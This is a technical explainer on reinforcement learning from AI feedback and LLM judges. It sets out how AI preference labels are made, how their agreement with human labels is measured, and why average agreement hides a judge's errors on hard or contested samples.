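# Why AI judges fail to reproduce human preference labels on hard samples

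## How AI preference labels are made and compared with human ones

Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) trains a language model on comparisons made by another language model. It is based on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which helped turn text predictors into assistants such as ChatGPT. In RLHF, people read two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one, and developers then train the model to write answers like the ones people picked. In RLAIF, a language model picks the better answer by following written instructions, and the rest of the procedure can stay the same.

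Replacing human labelers with an AI judge is cheap, and on average it works well. In the tests that made the practice popular, a strong model agreed with a person about as often as a second person did. But a model can reach that average and still do badly on a minority of pairs, and those pairs may matter disproportionately.

A *sample* is one prompt with two candidate answers. A *preference label* records which answer a labeller preferred. A *judge* is a language model that supplies these labels or scores a single answer. *Agreement* is the share of samples on which two labellers, human or machine, give the same label.

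### From preference labels to a trained model

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, an early use of this pipeline, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) set out to train a model at OpenAI to summarise posts from the forum site Reddit. They sampled pairs of summaries from various sources, mostly models, and paid labellers to compare them on a nine-point scale, from high confidence in one summary to high confidence in the other. They released 64,832 of these comparisons.

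Reinforcement learning needs a score for every summary the model writes during training, about a million in this case, which is more than a team of labellers could score. Stiennon and colleagues therefore first trained a *reward model*, a network that takes a post and a summary and outputs a single number, higher for summaries that labellers would tend to prefer. A reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusted the *policy*, the model they wanted to improve, so that its summaries got higher scores from the reward model. They also subtracted from the score a penalty that grows as the policy drifts from the model it started as, partly because a reward model is unreliable on text unlike its training data.

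Human raters preferred the summaries of a policy with 1.3 billion parameters in 61% of comparisons with summaries written by Reddit users. For a model ten times larger, trained only to imitate human summaries, the figure was 43%.

A labeller chooses between two answers, while a reward model scores one answer at a time. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons, connects the two. For a prompt x and answers A and B, it gives the probability of a preference for A as

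P(A preferred to B) = σ( r(x, A) − r(x, B) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here r is the reward, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%. If A's reward is higher by 1, 2 or 3, the probability is 73%, 88% or 95%. Only the difference matters, so adding 10 to every reward wouldn't change any probability. A single reward therefore has no meaning until someone fixes a zero point, which Stiennon and colleagues set at the average score of the human-written summaries.

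To train the reward model, developers minimise the following loss, averaged over all samples:

loss = −log σ( r(x, chosen answer) − r(x, rejected answer) ).

The reward model assigns a probability to the recorded label, and training raises that probability. Suppose the model currently gives A a reward 2 higher than B's. If the label also favours A, the loss is 0.13 and training changes little. If the label favours B, the loss is 2.13, and training pushes A's reward down and B's up. The push is equally strong whether a careful person or a mistaken judge produced the label, because the formula doesn't include the label's source.

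### How a language model produces a label

RLAIF is easy to try because training works the same way whether the labels come from people or an AI. Developers change the labelling step and keep everything after it. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) did this at Google in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, using the Reddit summaries and two sets of conversations in which people had compared an assistant's replies, one for helpfulness and the other for harmlessness. Their main judge was PaLM 2 Large, a general-purpose model they had not tuned for the task.

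The judge's prompt has up to four parts. It opens with instructions, which can be one line asking which summary is better or a longer text like the guidance that human annotators get. Some solved examples may follow. The next part contains the post and its two summaries, numbered 1 and 2. The prompt ends with "Preferred Summary=", so that the natural next token (the unit of text a language model reads and writes) is "1" or "2".

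Lee and colleagues computed each label from the probabilities that the judge assigned to the tokens "1" and "2", rather than from a written choice. They rescaled the two probabilities to add up to one. If the judge gives "1" a probability of 0.54 and "2" a probability of 0.36, with the remainder spread over other tokens, the label becomes 0.6 to 0.4 in favour of the first summary. In a variant with reasoning, they called the judge twice for each label. In the first call, the judge explained which summary is better. They then added the explanation to the prompt and called the judge again to get the two probabilities.

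Language models tend to favour an answer because of its position in the prompt, which is known as position bias, so Lee and colleagues ran every sample in both orders and averaged the results. If the judge gives summary A 0.6 when it comes first, as above, and 0.42 when it comes second, the average is 0.51. That label slightly favours A, even though the judge favoured whichever summary came first and showed no real preference between the two.

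Lee and colleagues trained the reward model on the fractions rather than on bare choices. With fractional labels, the loss is lowest when the reward model's probability matches the label. A label of 0.51 therefore trains it to give the two responses nearly equal rewards, while a label of 0.95 trains it to give one a reward about 3 higher than the other. Uncertain labels do less harm this way, provided that the judge is uncertain when its choice is likely to be wrong. A label of 0.95 for the wrong answer does as much harm as a bare choice would.

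To find out how good the labels were, Lee and colleagues compared them with the human labels already in the datasets. Their score, which they call AI labeler alignment, is agreement with the human label:

agreement = (samples on which the judge's more probable answer is the one the human chose) / (all samples).

Random guessing would score 50%. The score ignores the judge's confidence, so giving the human-preferred answer a probability of 0.51 counts as much as giving it 0.99. It also treats the human label as correct, although only one labeller judged most of the comparisons in the Reddit data. If that labeller chose the worse summary by mistake, a judge that chose the better one would be marked wrong.

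### Why developers adopted AI labels

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), at the AI company Anthropic, were the first to train a model this way, in *Constitutional AI*. RLHF typically takes tens of thousands of human labels. Nobody can read that many and say what a model will learn from them as a whole, and a developer who changes the objective has to collect new ones. Bai and colleagues also wanted ways to supervise AI systems without a person checking everything, because they expected these systems to match or exceed people at more and more tasks.

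"Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback" used a "constitution" of 16 short principles about harmlessness. For each pair of answers to a provocative prompt, a language model was given one principle, drawn at random, and asked whether answer (A) or (B) fit it better. As in the later Google work, the model's probabilities for the two options became the label. This produced 182,831 AI labels for harmlessness. In this original version of RLAIF, humans still judged helpfulness, providing 135,296 labels, and one reward model was trained on both sets.

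Early tests of AI judges included hard samples. Bai and colleagues had 221 comparisons their group had written earlier, but models already picked the better answer well over 90% of the time, so the researchers wrote 217 harder ones, mostly subtle tests of harmlessness. On the combined set, language models acting as judges came close to a reward model trained on several hundred thousand human labels. Based on the trend, Bai and colleagues expected models larger than their biggest, which had 52 billion parameters, to be competitive with the reward model.

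Crowdworkers then rated the assistant trained on AI labels as more harmless than one trained on human labels for both qualities. However, Bai and colleagues had told these crowdworkers that if two answers were equally harmless, they should prefer one that explained its objection over an evasive one. The people who supplied the older human labels had no such instruction and had probably rewarded evasion. Some of the advantage may therefore come from better instructions, which human labellers could have received too.

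*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) made the use of AI judges respectable by supplying a missing check, a direct comparison of a judge with people on the same samples. The researchers wrote 80 two-part questions in eight categories, from writing to mathematics, collected answers from six models, and had 58 people, mostly graduate students, vote on pairs of answers. OpenAI's GPT-4 voted on the same pairs and agreed with the human voters 85% of the time, while the human voters agreed with each other 81% of the time.

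Those two figures leave out ties. Zheng and colleagues recorded a tie whenever GPT-4 reversed its choice after they swapped the two answers, so the 85% covers only votes where GPT-4 chose the same answer in both orders and the person had a clear preference. On the first part of each question, that was 859 of 1,343 votes. With ties included, GPT-4 still agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other, but the rates fell to 66% and 63%, where guessing would give 33%. Agreement also ranged from 70% when the models that wrote the answers were similar in quality to nearly 100% when they were far apart.

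Lee and colleagues trained one policy on AI labels and another on human labels. Human raters then compared each policy with the baseline model from which training had started.

| What human raters judged | Trained on AI labels | Trained on human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries preferred to the baseline's | 71% | 73% |
| Helpful replies preferred to the baseline's | 63% | 64% |
| Replies rated harmless (baseline: 64%) | 88% | 76% |

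The small differences in the first two rows are not statistically significant, and raters had no clear favourite when they compared the two policies directly on those tasks. Some of the gain over the baseline comes from longer summaries, which averaged more than 160 characters for both trained policies and 132 for the baseline. With a statistical correction for length, the 71% and 73% fall to 59% and 61%, so the two policies remain about equal.

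Lee and colleagues estimated that an AI label cost 6 US cents, including judging each pair in both orders, and a human label cost 67 cents. These estimates used 2023 prices and excluded the cost of training annotators or setting up the judge.

Equal win rates do not show that the labels were equally good, however. The reward model trained on AI labels for summaries picked the human-preferred summary in 74.2% of held-out pairs, compared with 79.3% for the one trained on human labels. The gap was wider for helpfulness, at 67.8% against 76.0%. Lee and colleagues consider the gap natural because the human labels for training and testing came from the same source, and they argue that the trained policy is the better test. Their argument is reasonable if the aim is a good general summariser, but less reassuring for a developer who wants a model to learn the particular preferences in the labels.

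AI feedback is now an ordinary part of training. Anthropic's technical report on Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) lists both RLHF and RLAIF among the techniques used. According to the company's announcement *Claude's new constitution* (January 2026), Claude itself uses the constitution, now a long statement of the values Anthropic wants the model to have, to construct training data that include rankings of possible responses. Hired workers still help through "preference selection", according to Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 5 (July 2026).

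### The samples behind the 78% figure

With its best prompt, PaLM 2 Large agreed with the human labels on 78.0% of the summarisation samples. Lee and colleagues compared this with the 73–77% human agreement that Stiennon and colleagues had estimated for the same dataset, and concluded that the judge performs well in absolute terms. A reader would naturally infer that the judge matched or slightly exceeded the human level.

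The two figures come from different kinds of samples. Before scoring the judge on summaries, Lee and colleagues kept only samples on which the annotator was highly confident about which summary was better, meaning a score of 1, 2, 8 or 9 on the nine-point scale. This filter and some random thinning left 3,000 to 4,000 samples.

Stiennon and colleagues applied no such filter to the human figures, so the judge was tested on easier comparisons than the people were. The 77% is how often labellers agreed with the researchers, and the 73% is how often the researchers agreed with each other, both on pairs of summaries from a single model. They excluded comparisons where someone was indifferent but did not otherwise filter by confidence, and they attributed much of the disagreement to the comparisons being difficult and subjective.

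It is hard to say how much easier the filtered set is for people, but the original project gives some indication. To get cleaner labels for choosing between reward models, Stiennon and colleagues calculated a confidence threshold for each labeller, above which they expected agreement with the researchers to average 80%. Lee and colleagues applied the same cutoffs to every labeller, so 80% is only a rough guide to how well people would do on their filtered set. It is still a fairer comparison than 73%, and the judge's 78% seems only slightly below it.

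The other two tasks had no confidence filter, and their best agreement was 69.1% for helpfulness and 72.1% for harmlessness. The tasks and annotators also differed, so the higher agreement on summaries cannot be attributed to the filter alone. The more serious gap in the evidence is that Lee and colleagues give no agreement figure for the samples the filter removed, where people were unsure. They still trained the reward model on AI labels for the full training set, including doubtful samples.

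*RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method that sends human annotators only the samples an AI judge has probably labelled wrong. It names five factors that keep AI feedback from fully replicating human annotation: the wording of the judge's prompt, the complexity of the task, the judge's biases, its general capability, and the generator-discriminator gap, which is the difference between how well a model produces good answers and how well it tells good answers from bad ones. The paper also claims that the samples that are hard for a judge are often the most important ones for adapting a model to a specialised task.

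Xu and colleagues make both statements in their introduction, relying mainly on earlier work. The second matters more. For example, a company that tunes a model to its own compliance rules gains little from labels on pairs that any general-purpose model could have sorted, because the base model has probably absorbed those preferences already. If Xu and colleagues are right, a judge could match people on four samples in five and still be least useful on the remaining samples, which are the ones the company wanted labeled.

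## How far humans agree, and what average agreement hides

A judge's rate of agreement with people means little without the rate at which people agree with each other on the same samples, counted in the same way. PaLM 2 Large agreed with people on 78% of the filtered summary samples. If two people agree on 95% of those samples, the judge makes many mistakes that a person would avoid. If they agree on only 70%, then 78% is close to the highest possible score, because a judge can't match both people when they choose different answers. Even a judge that always picked the more popular answer would reach about 82% at best.

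### Three measures of agreement

*Raw agreement*, the measure used so far, is the share of labels that match, including those that match by chance. Someone who flipped a coin without reading the answers would still match another labeller half the time.

*Cohen's kappa* removes that credit for a pair of labellers:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is raw agreement, and p_e is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each labeller picks each option. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Suppose two labellers agree on 85% of samples. If each picks answer A half the time, they would agree by chance on 50% of samples (25% on A and 25% on B), and kappa is 0.70. If each picks A 90% of the time, they would agree by chance on 82% (81% on A and 1% on B), and kappa falls to 0.17.

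*Krippendorff's alpha* starts from disagreement. It works for any number of labellers, even if different people labelled different samples:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is how often two labels for the same sample differ, and D_e is how often two labels drawn at random from the whole dataset differ. Suppose three people label four samples AAA, BBB, AAB and ABB. In each of the two mixed samples, two of the three possible pairs differ, so D_o is the average of 0, 0, 2/3 and 2/3, or 0.33. The dataset holds six As and six Bs. Whichever label is drawn first, 6 of the remaining 11 differ from it, so D_e is 0.55 and alpha is 0.39. For graded labels, weighted versions of kappa and alpha treat strong opposite preferences as a worse disagreement than a small difference in degree.

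People agree only modestly when they label preference data. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, had 33 computer science students label 720 samples from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, with two students labeling each sample. With "no preference" as a third option, the two students agreed on 59% of samples, for a weighted kappa of 0.40. Kappa rose to 0.64 when the researchers removed the samples on which the students disagreed most strongly, about 13% of the total.

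The same students also scored each answer separately, at a different time. The preference implied by a student's scores matched that student's direct choice on only 60% of samples. Some of the disagreement between people may therefore come from individuals answering differently when the question changes. But Dsouza and Kovatchev deliberately left "quality" undefined, and stricter instructions might have produced more consistent labels.

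### How a coin flip can match human agreement

Suppose a dataset has two halves. On every sample in the easy half, 95% of annotators prefer the same answer. On every sample in the split half, 60% prefer one answer and 40% prefer the other. Two random annotators agree when both pick the majority answer or both pick the minority answer:

easy half: 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5%

split half: 0.60² + 0.40² = 52%

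The average is 71.25%, which researchers would report as human agreement. A judge can beat that figure in more than one way.

| Agreement with a random annotator | Easy half | Split half | All samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another random annotator | 90.5% | 52% | 71.25% |
| Judge that always picks the majority answer | 95% | 60% | 77.5% |
| Judge that picks the majority answer on the easy half and flips a coin on the split half | 95% | 50% | 72.5% |

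The majority judge does better than a person because it never takes the minority side, as people sometimes do. The coin-flipping judge also does better, despite having no ability on half the dataset, because it gains 4.5 points over people on the easy half and loses only 2 on the split half. Correcting for chance doesn't change the order. If A and B are equally common, kappa is 0.425 for two people, 0.45 for the coin-flipping judge and 0.55 for the majority judge. So a judge can match human agreement without being competent on hard samples.

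Elangovan, Xu and colleagues found a similar pattern in real data in *Beyond correlation* (2024). In one of their datasets, five people labelled each pair of sentences by whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Overall, alpha was 0.70 among the people and 0.72 between the human majority and the judge, Claude 3 Sonnet. On the 16% of items where people disagreed most, alpha was 0.04 among people and 0.37 between the judge and the human majority, so the judge looked much better than a person. On the 58% where all five people agreed, the judge gave a different label 11% of the time. In a second dataset of the same kind, the judge differed from unanimous human labels 20% of the time. They report the same pattern for human votes on MT-Bench, the question set from Zheng and colleagues' study of GPT-4.

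The comparison slightly favors humans, because choosing items on which five people agreed sets human agreement at 100% by construction. A sixth person would probably have disagreed on some of them too. Still, a judge that disagrees with a unanimous panel on one item in five has a weakness that the overall figures hide. Kappa and alpha don't reveal it either, because they correct for chance agreement, whereas a model tends to repeat its errors. Claude's labels agreed almost perfectly across 20 runs, with an alpha of 0.93 even on the items that divided people most.

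Some researchers leave out the samples on which people disagree. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) computes judges' accuracy on MT-Bench only from the 1,132 of 1,814 comparisons with unanimous human votes. Each remaining sample then has a clear right answer, but the accuracy covers only the easier 62% of the data. For the full set, the paper uses a different score, based on the distance between the judge's output and the average human vote.

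The choice of measure can also lead a developer to pick the wrong judge. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) found in experiments that the judge selected by common validation methods performed 34% worse than the one selected by allowing for samples with several acceptable ratings.

### Whose labels count

The worked example treats annotators as interchangeable. In practice, a developer chooses whether to hire crowd workers or specialists, and that choice may affect the judge's score.

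MultiPref is a public dataset of 10,461 samples with answers from six models, each labelled by two crowd workers and two screened domain experts. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) examines the 2,885 samples on which the two crowd workers agreed with each other and so did the two experts. The crowd and the experts gave different labels on 23.6% of these, counting a tie as a label, and chose opposite winners on 9.2%, or about 265 samples. Across the whole dataset, the two experts disagreed on 50.1% of samples, though some of these disagreements may be cases where one expert chose a winner and the other called a tie.

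The 9.2% alone does not show that experts and crowd workers have different preferences. In the worked example, two pairs of annotators drawn from the same population would choose opposite winners on 11% of the samples where each pair was unanimous, because both members of a pair sometimes hold the minority view. A fairer test would compare Jha's 9.2% with the reversal rate for pairs that mix experts and crowd workers at random, but the paper doesn't include this comparison. The figure does show that agreement between two annotators, even two experts, is a weak guarantee that a label is right.

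Jha also ran three open-weight judges, two Qwen models and Google's Gemma 4, on 2,500 samples each. On samples where a judge gave the same verdict in both orders, all three agreed more with the crowd than with the experts, by 6.9, 5.2 and 3.7 percentage points. In the analysis that Jha had chosen as primary before running the study, which covers all 2,500 samples, all three judges still agreed more with the crowd, but the gaps shrink to between 2.2 and 4.3 points, and for two of the judges the confidence interval reaches zero. Jha suggests that this may be because the models learned crowd preferences from their training data, but could not test the idea without knowing what that data was.

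Experts and crowd workers disagreed about as often when the two competing models were far apart in quality as when they were similar, which suggests that they don't differ only over close calls. Jha sorted the samples into three groups, from closely matched models to widely separated ones, and the two pools gave different labels on 48.1%, 50.3% and 51.4% of the samples, respectively. These rates depend on how Jha settled cases where a pool was split, but the lack of a trend is still surprising, because GPT-4's agreement with people in Zheng and colleagues' study rose steeply as the models grew further apart. The gap between two models' average quality may be a poor guide to the gap between two particular answers.

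Despite these disagreements, both pools ranked the six models in the same order because the reversals largely cancelled out, but Jha estimates an 86% chance that at least one model would change places in a ranking of ten models. The study has a single author, only six models and three mid-sized judges, so it can't establish how judges lean in general. But it gives a reason to ask who supplied the labels when a developer reports that a judge "agrees with humans".

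### Why annotators diverge

More labels per sample would average out disagreement if it came mostly from carelessness. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined MultiPref and HelpSteer2, a dataset in which three to five people rated each answer for helpfulness. It counted a sample as diverging if annotators disagreed about which answer was better and at least one had more than a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of samples in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 diverged.

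The researchers then read small random subsets of these samples and sorted the reasons into ten categories. A sample could have several reasons, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Reason for the disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| A prompt with several valid readings | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
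| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal for lack of ability | 4% | 4% |
| One answer complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Both answers refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

One user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One answer ran to 356 words and the other to 53, and neither length is a mistake. Most of the categories also cover differences that aren't mistakes, which is why Zhang and colleagues reject the usual treatment of disagreement as noise. The last row is an exception, because an answer with a factual error is worse whether or not an annotator notices the error. Some annotators may therefore have been wrong on up to a quarter of the diverging HelpSteer2 samples.

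To see how a judge handles samples on which people disagree, Zhang and colleagues used the prompt from Arena-Hard, a benchmark that relies on AI judges, and counted how often the judge picked a winner instead of calling a tie. On MultiPref, it picked a winner on 73.1% of the samples where annotators agreed on the better answer and 73.8% of those where they disagreed. It did so on only 42.6% of the samples that most annotators had called a tie. The judge could recognise answers of similar quality to some extent, but it treated samples that divided annotators like those on which they agreed. On HelpSteer2, it picked a winner less often, on 64.6% of the samples with agreement and 57.3% of those with disagreement.

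When people were divided between an answer that complied with a provocative request and one that refused, the judge preferred the complying answer 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. When both answers refused, it favoured those that suggested professional help over those that plainly said the model could not comply. In a separate test on ambiguous prompts, answers that covered several readings averaged 8.48 out of 10, compared with 6.94 for answers that asked the user to clarify.

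Zhang and colleagues think an ideal judge would call a tie on such samples. That suits a developer who wants to respect both sides, or who has decided that the model should always refuse if some users think it should. The majority answer is better for a developer who needs one label per sample, because it will satisfy more people than a tie or a coin flip. A judge could serve both kinds of developer by reporting how divided people are likely to be.

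Reward models trained in the standard way don't identify the samples people disagree on. Zhang and colleagues measured how well several of them separated strongly contested samples from the rest, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Every standard model scored below 0.5, even when its training data included each annotator's label instead of just the majority's. They then trained models that predict a range of rewards for each answer, where a wide range means people are likely to differ. The best of these scored 0.615 on MultiPref and 0.648 on HelpSteer2, and predicted the preferences themselves about as accurately as the standard models. These scores are an improvement, but still too low to pick out contested samples reliably.

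### Stricter tests for replacing annotators

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a test that compares the judge with each person it might replace. The test needs at least three annotators and typically 50 to 100 samples. Researchers leave out one annotator at a time and check, on each sample, whether the judge or that person agrees better with the remaining annotators. Because the judge is cheaper, its win rate gets a bonus of 10 percentage points against crowd workers and 20 against experts. The judge beats an annotator if its win rate plus the bonus is higher than the annotator's by a statistically significant margin, and it passes the test if it beats at least half of the annotators.

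The test accounts for human disagreement by comparing the judge and the left-out person against the same remaining annotators. On MT-Bench, GPT-4o matched the majority of experts on 68% of samples, while pairs of experts agreed on 66%, yet GPT-4o and the five other models all failed the test. These failures may reflect a lack of data, since there were only three experts and 120 samples. Calderon and colleagues warn that a judge is less likely to pass when annotators disagree a lot, because the remaining annotators then provide an inconsistent standard.

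They also prove that, when the choice is between fixed options, the best possible judge under this test is one that always gives the majority answer. But the coin-flipping judge from the worked example would also pass, given enough samples. With three annotators, it does better than the left-out person 1.25 percentage points more often than it does worse, before any allowance, because its advantage on the easy half again outweighs its failure on the split half.

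Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *ALTRA-TEST*, extend the method to datasets in which different people labelled different samples, which is common in preference data. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Draw samples at random, with repeats allowed, and three human labels for each.
2. Calculate alpha for the human labels, then replace one label in each set of three with the judge's and calculate alpha again.
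3. Allow alpha to fall by up to a tenth of the human disagreement, or 0.1 × (1 − human alpha).
4. Repeat the steps several hundred times. The judge passes if the fall stays within the allowance in at least 95% of the repetitions.

Omar and colleagues tested 18 models as judges on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. Judges passed in 71 of 201 judge-dataset combinations with a standard reasoning prompt, and in 95 with the best of up to five prompts for each combination. Results depended heavily on the dataset. On MultiPref, human labels had an alpha of 0.28. Adding labels from Gemini 3.1 Pro raised alpha to 0.33, while adding labels from GPT-5.6 Terra lowered it to 0.24.

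A judge can pass against the whole pool of annotators and still agree poorly with some of the people in it. In one dataset, 123 annotators from 13 overlapping demographic groups rated the safety of conversations. Four judges passed against the full pool, but only one, Gemma 3 12B, passed within every group. The other three failed among Latinx annotators. They missed by small margins, and testing 13 groups separately gives a judge more chances to fail, so these failures are more a warning sign than proof of bias.

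Running the test on the hard samples alone doesn't solve the coin-flip problem when people barely agree on those samples. A set of three labels contains three pairs, and replacing one label with a coin flip leaves only one pair of human labels. The other two pairs match only by chance, so alpha drops to about a third. In the full worked example, human alpha is 0.425, and a judge that flipped a coin on every sample would lower it by 0.28. This exceeds the allowance of 0.06, so the judge fails. On the split half, human alpha is just 0.04. The same judge can lower it by at most about 0.03, while the allowance has grown to almost 0.10, so the judge passes.

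Omar and colleagues found the same effect in simulations. A random judge never passed the test when human alpha was between 0.1 and 0.2. It passed in 6% to 12% of runs when alpha was between 0.05 and 0.1, and in 62% to 92% of runs below that. They advise against using the test when human alpha is under 0.2, and most of their datasets of preferences between generated outputs fell below that level. When people disagree that much, their labels have too little in common to distinguish a good judge from a random one.

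## Samples hard for everyone and samples hard only for the judge

Researchers call samples "hard" for very different reasons. People may disagree about which answer they prefer, or the two answers may be almost equally good. One answer may be right and the other wrong, with no quick way to tell which. Or people may find the choice easy while the judge gets it wrong. A mismatch between the judge's label and a human label means something different in each case, and the judge isn't always wrong.

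### Four kinds of hard sample

On a *human-split sample*, careful annotators disagree. Suppose a user writes that her sister made an unkind joke about her in a wedding speech, and asks whether to bring it up. One answer advises her to raise it gently and the other to let it go. If half of all annotators prefer each answer, an AI label can be wrong about what a particular person or group prefers, but there is no overall preference for it to get wrong. The judge can still err by reporting near-certainty when people are divided.

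In a *near-tie*, hardly anyone cares which answer wins. For example, one answer might read "From Monday, the number 14 bus leaves at 8:10 instead of 8:00", while the other gives the same information in a different order. An AI label that contradicts the human one does not harm the user, and the mistake is to record a preference for either answer.

A *hard-to-verify sample* has a right answer that takes work to establish. Suppose a user asks how many ways eight people can sit around a table if two of them refuse to sit together, counting rotations as the same. One answer gives 3,600 and the other 4,320. The first is correct, and the second comes from forgetting that the two people can swap seats. A label favoring 4,320 is wrong whether it comes from an AI or a human. If most annotators guess, agreement with them is a poor test of the judge.

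On a *judge-hard sample*, people largely agree and the judge is wrong or unstable. Suppose a user asks for at most twenty words because he is reading on a watch. One answer has fifteen words, and the other is a well-organised 150-word list. Nearly everyone picks the short answer, but the judge picks the list or whichever answer comes first. Here the AI label is simply wrong, and almost any person could correct it.

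A sample can move between these groups. The seating problem looks human-split if annotators guess and judge-hard if they all work it out. Annotators could settle their disagreement about the seating with an hour and a pen and paper, but they would still disagree about the wedding speech however long they spent on it.

Ordinary preference data often can't show whether annotators disagree or see no difference between the answers, because many datasets force them to choose. Suppose 60% of people pick answer A. Perhaps 60% prefer A and 40% prefer B. Or perhaps 20% prefer A and the other 80% see no difference and flip a coin, which adds another 40% for A. *BayesJudge* (Zhang, Meng et al., 2026) proves that forced choices alone can't reveal how many people see a tie, however many labels a developer collects. To measure that, developers need to let annotators report ties.

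In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (Bamberger, Saenger and colleagues, 2026), 288 people compared pairs of arguments for banning single-use plastics and chose the better one, with no option to call a tie. Two people agreed only 56% of the time. The judge, GPT-5-mini, matched the majority on 72% of the pairs. The other 28% could be near-ties, real differences of opinion or errors by the judge, and the votes aren't enough to tell which.

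The judge's uncertainty is also hard to interpret. *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (2026) separates the spread of opinion among experts, which more labels can't remove, from the judge's uncertainty about what that spread is. A judge that gives each answer 50% may have correctly predicted an even split among experts, or it may have no basis for predicting the split. The usual measure of uncertainty, the entropy of the judge's predicted distribution, adds the two together. The paper tests the distinction by having a model judge dice for which the bias and the disagreement among raters were known exactly. The model's stated confidence did not predict how wrong it was.

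### The case for shared ambiguity

Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, argue that models and people disagree mostly because some texts are ambiguous for both. They drew 100 texts from each of 14 published political science studies and chose one yes-or-no question per study, such as whether a campaign message attacks the opponent. Thirteen models, ranging from Mistral 7B to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, answered each question using a codebook, a written set of definitions and rules. The three authors, all doctoral students trained in political science, coded the same texts with the same codebooks, without discussing difficult cases.

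If ambiguity causes the disagreement, models should differ from people mainly on texts that also divide people. To test this, Nakamura and colleagues held out one coder at a time. They called a text clear if the other two coders agreed and ambiguous if they didn't, and counted how often each model matched the held-out coder. They also measured disagreement among the models as the chance that two labels drawn at random from the 13 models differ. The table shows the results separately for the seven studies where the coders agreed most and the seven where they agreed least.

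| | Higher-reliability studies | Lower-reliability studies |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement among the coders (alpha) | 0.61 | 0.28 |
| Agreement between models and coders, without Mistral 7B (alpha) | 0.47 to 0.64 | 0.29 to 0.44 |
| Models match the held-out coder on clear texts | 89% | 81% |
| Models match the held-out coder on ambiguous texts | 66% | 65% |
| Two models differ when all three coders agree | 7.5% | 8.5% |
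| Two models differ when the coders split | 25.0% | 23.9% |

Some of the fall from 89% to 66% is due to the method, since even a perfect model can't match both sides when people disagree. The disagreement among models is better evidence because it doesn't depend on predicting a particular person's preference.

Subject specialists also disagreed more on the texts that divided the models. For each of two studies, two or three experts coded 20 texts. They agreed with each other 93% of the time on the texts where the models agreed most, and 60% of the time on those where the models agreed least. The check covered only 40 texts, but it suggests that a lack of expertise among the three authors doesn't fully explain the difficulty.

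Models disagree with people at a higher rate on ambiguous texts, but most texts aren't ambiguous, so many disagreements could still fall on clear ones. The published averages allow a rough estimate. In the higher-reliability studies, two coders agreed on 87% of texts on average, so all three agreed on about 81%. After excluding cases where the held-out coder was the lone dissenter, the average model contradicted all three coders on roughly 7% of these unanimous texts. These cases make up nearly four in ten of all disagreements between a model and a coder. In the lower-reliability studies, the share is closer to a quarter. Most disagreements therefore fall on texts that divide people, but a substantial minority fall on texts where all three coders agree. The average includes several small models, and the strongest ones may do better.

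Ambiguity can also come from the instructions. In one of the 14 studies, coders read advice to US presidents during Cold War crises and decided whether each passage was mainly about an adversary's politics or about military matters. With the original codebook, alpha among the coders was about 0.27. Nakamura and colleagues then wrote a version with clearer definitions, explicit rules for what to include and exclude, and guidance on mixed passages. When the same people recoded the same texts, alpha rose to 0.64. Most recent models also moved closer to the coders, with several reaching between 0.54 and 0.64.

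The human coders may have improved partly through practice, since they had seen the texts before and one of the authors had written the new codebook. The models had no such advantage, so their improvement is more convincing. However, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B did worse with the longer codebook, so clearer instructions help only models that can follow them.

Small changes to the prompt mattered most on texts that divided human coders. Nakamura and colleagues tested seven open-weight models on all 64 combinations of six optional prompt parts, such as the definition of the topic and the assigned role. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B, in the higher-reliability studies, the chance that two prompts gave different labels was 4% when the coders agreed and 17% when they split. Five other models showed the same pattern, but Mistral 7B did not. Adding explicit classification rules raised the models' agreement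 with the coders the most, but only by about 3 percentage points.

Label changes across repeated runs of the same prompt were a less dependable signal. Over ten runs with random sampling, GPT-OSS changed its label at least once on 41% of the texts the coders disagreed on and 11% of the others. Gemma 3 27B did so on only 2% and 1%, respectively.

Newer models also tend to choose "hard to say" more often where people disagree. In *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?*, Zheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) put 14 questions about each of 220 US Supreme Court opinions to three law-trained annotators and ten models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5. One question was whether the opinion follows a law's text or its purpose. Each question had three options, one of which was "hard to say". Every model chose "hard to say" more often when the annotators split two to one than when they agreed, and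 most often when all three gave different labels. The last result is weaker evidence, because three different labels always include one human "hard to say", and a model that chose it may have just agreed with that annotator.

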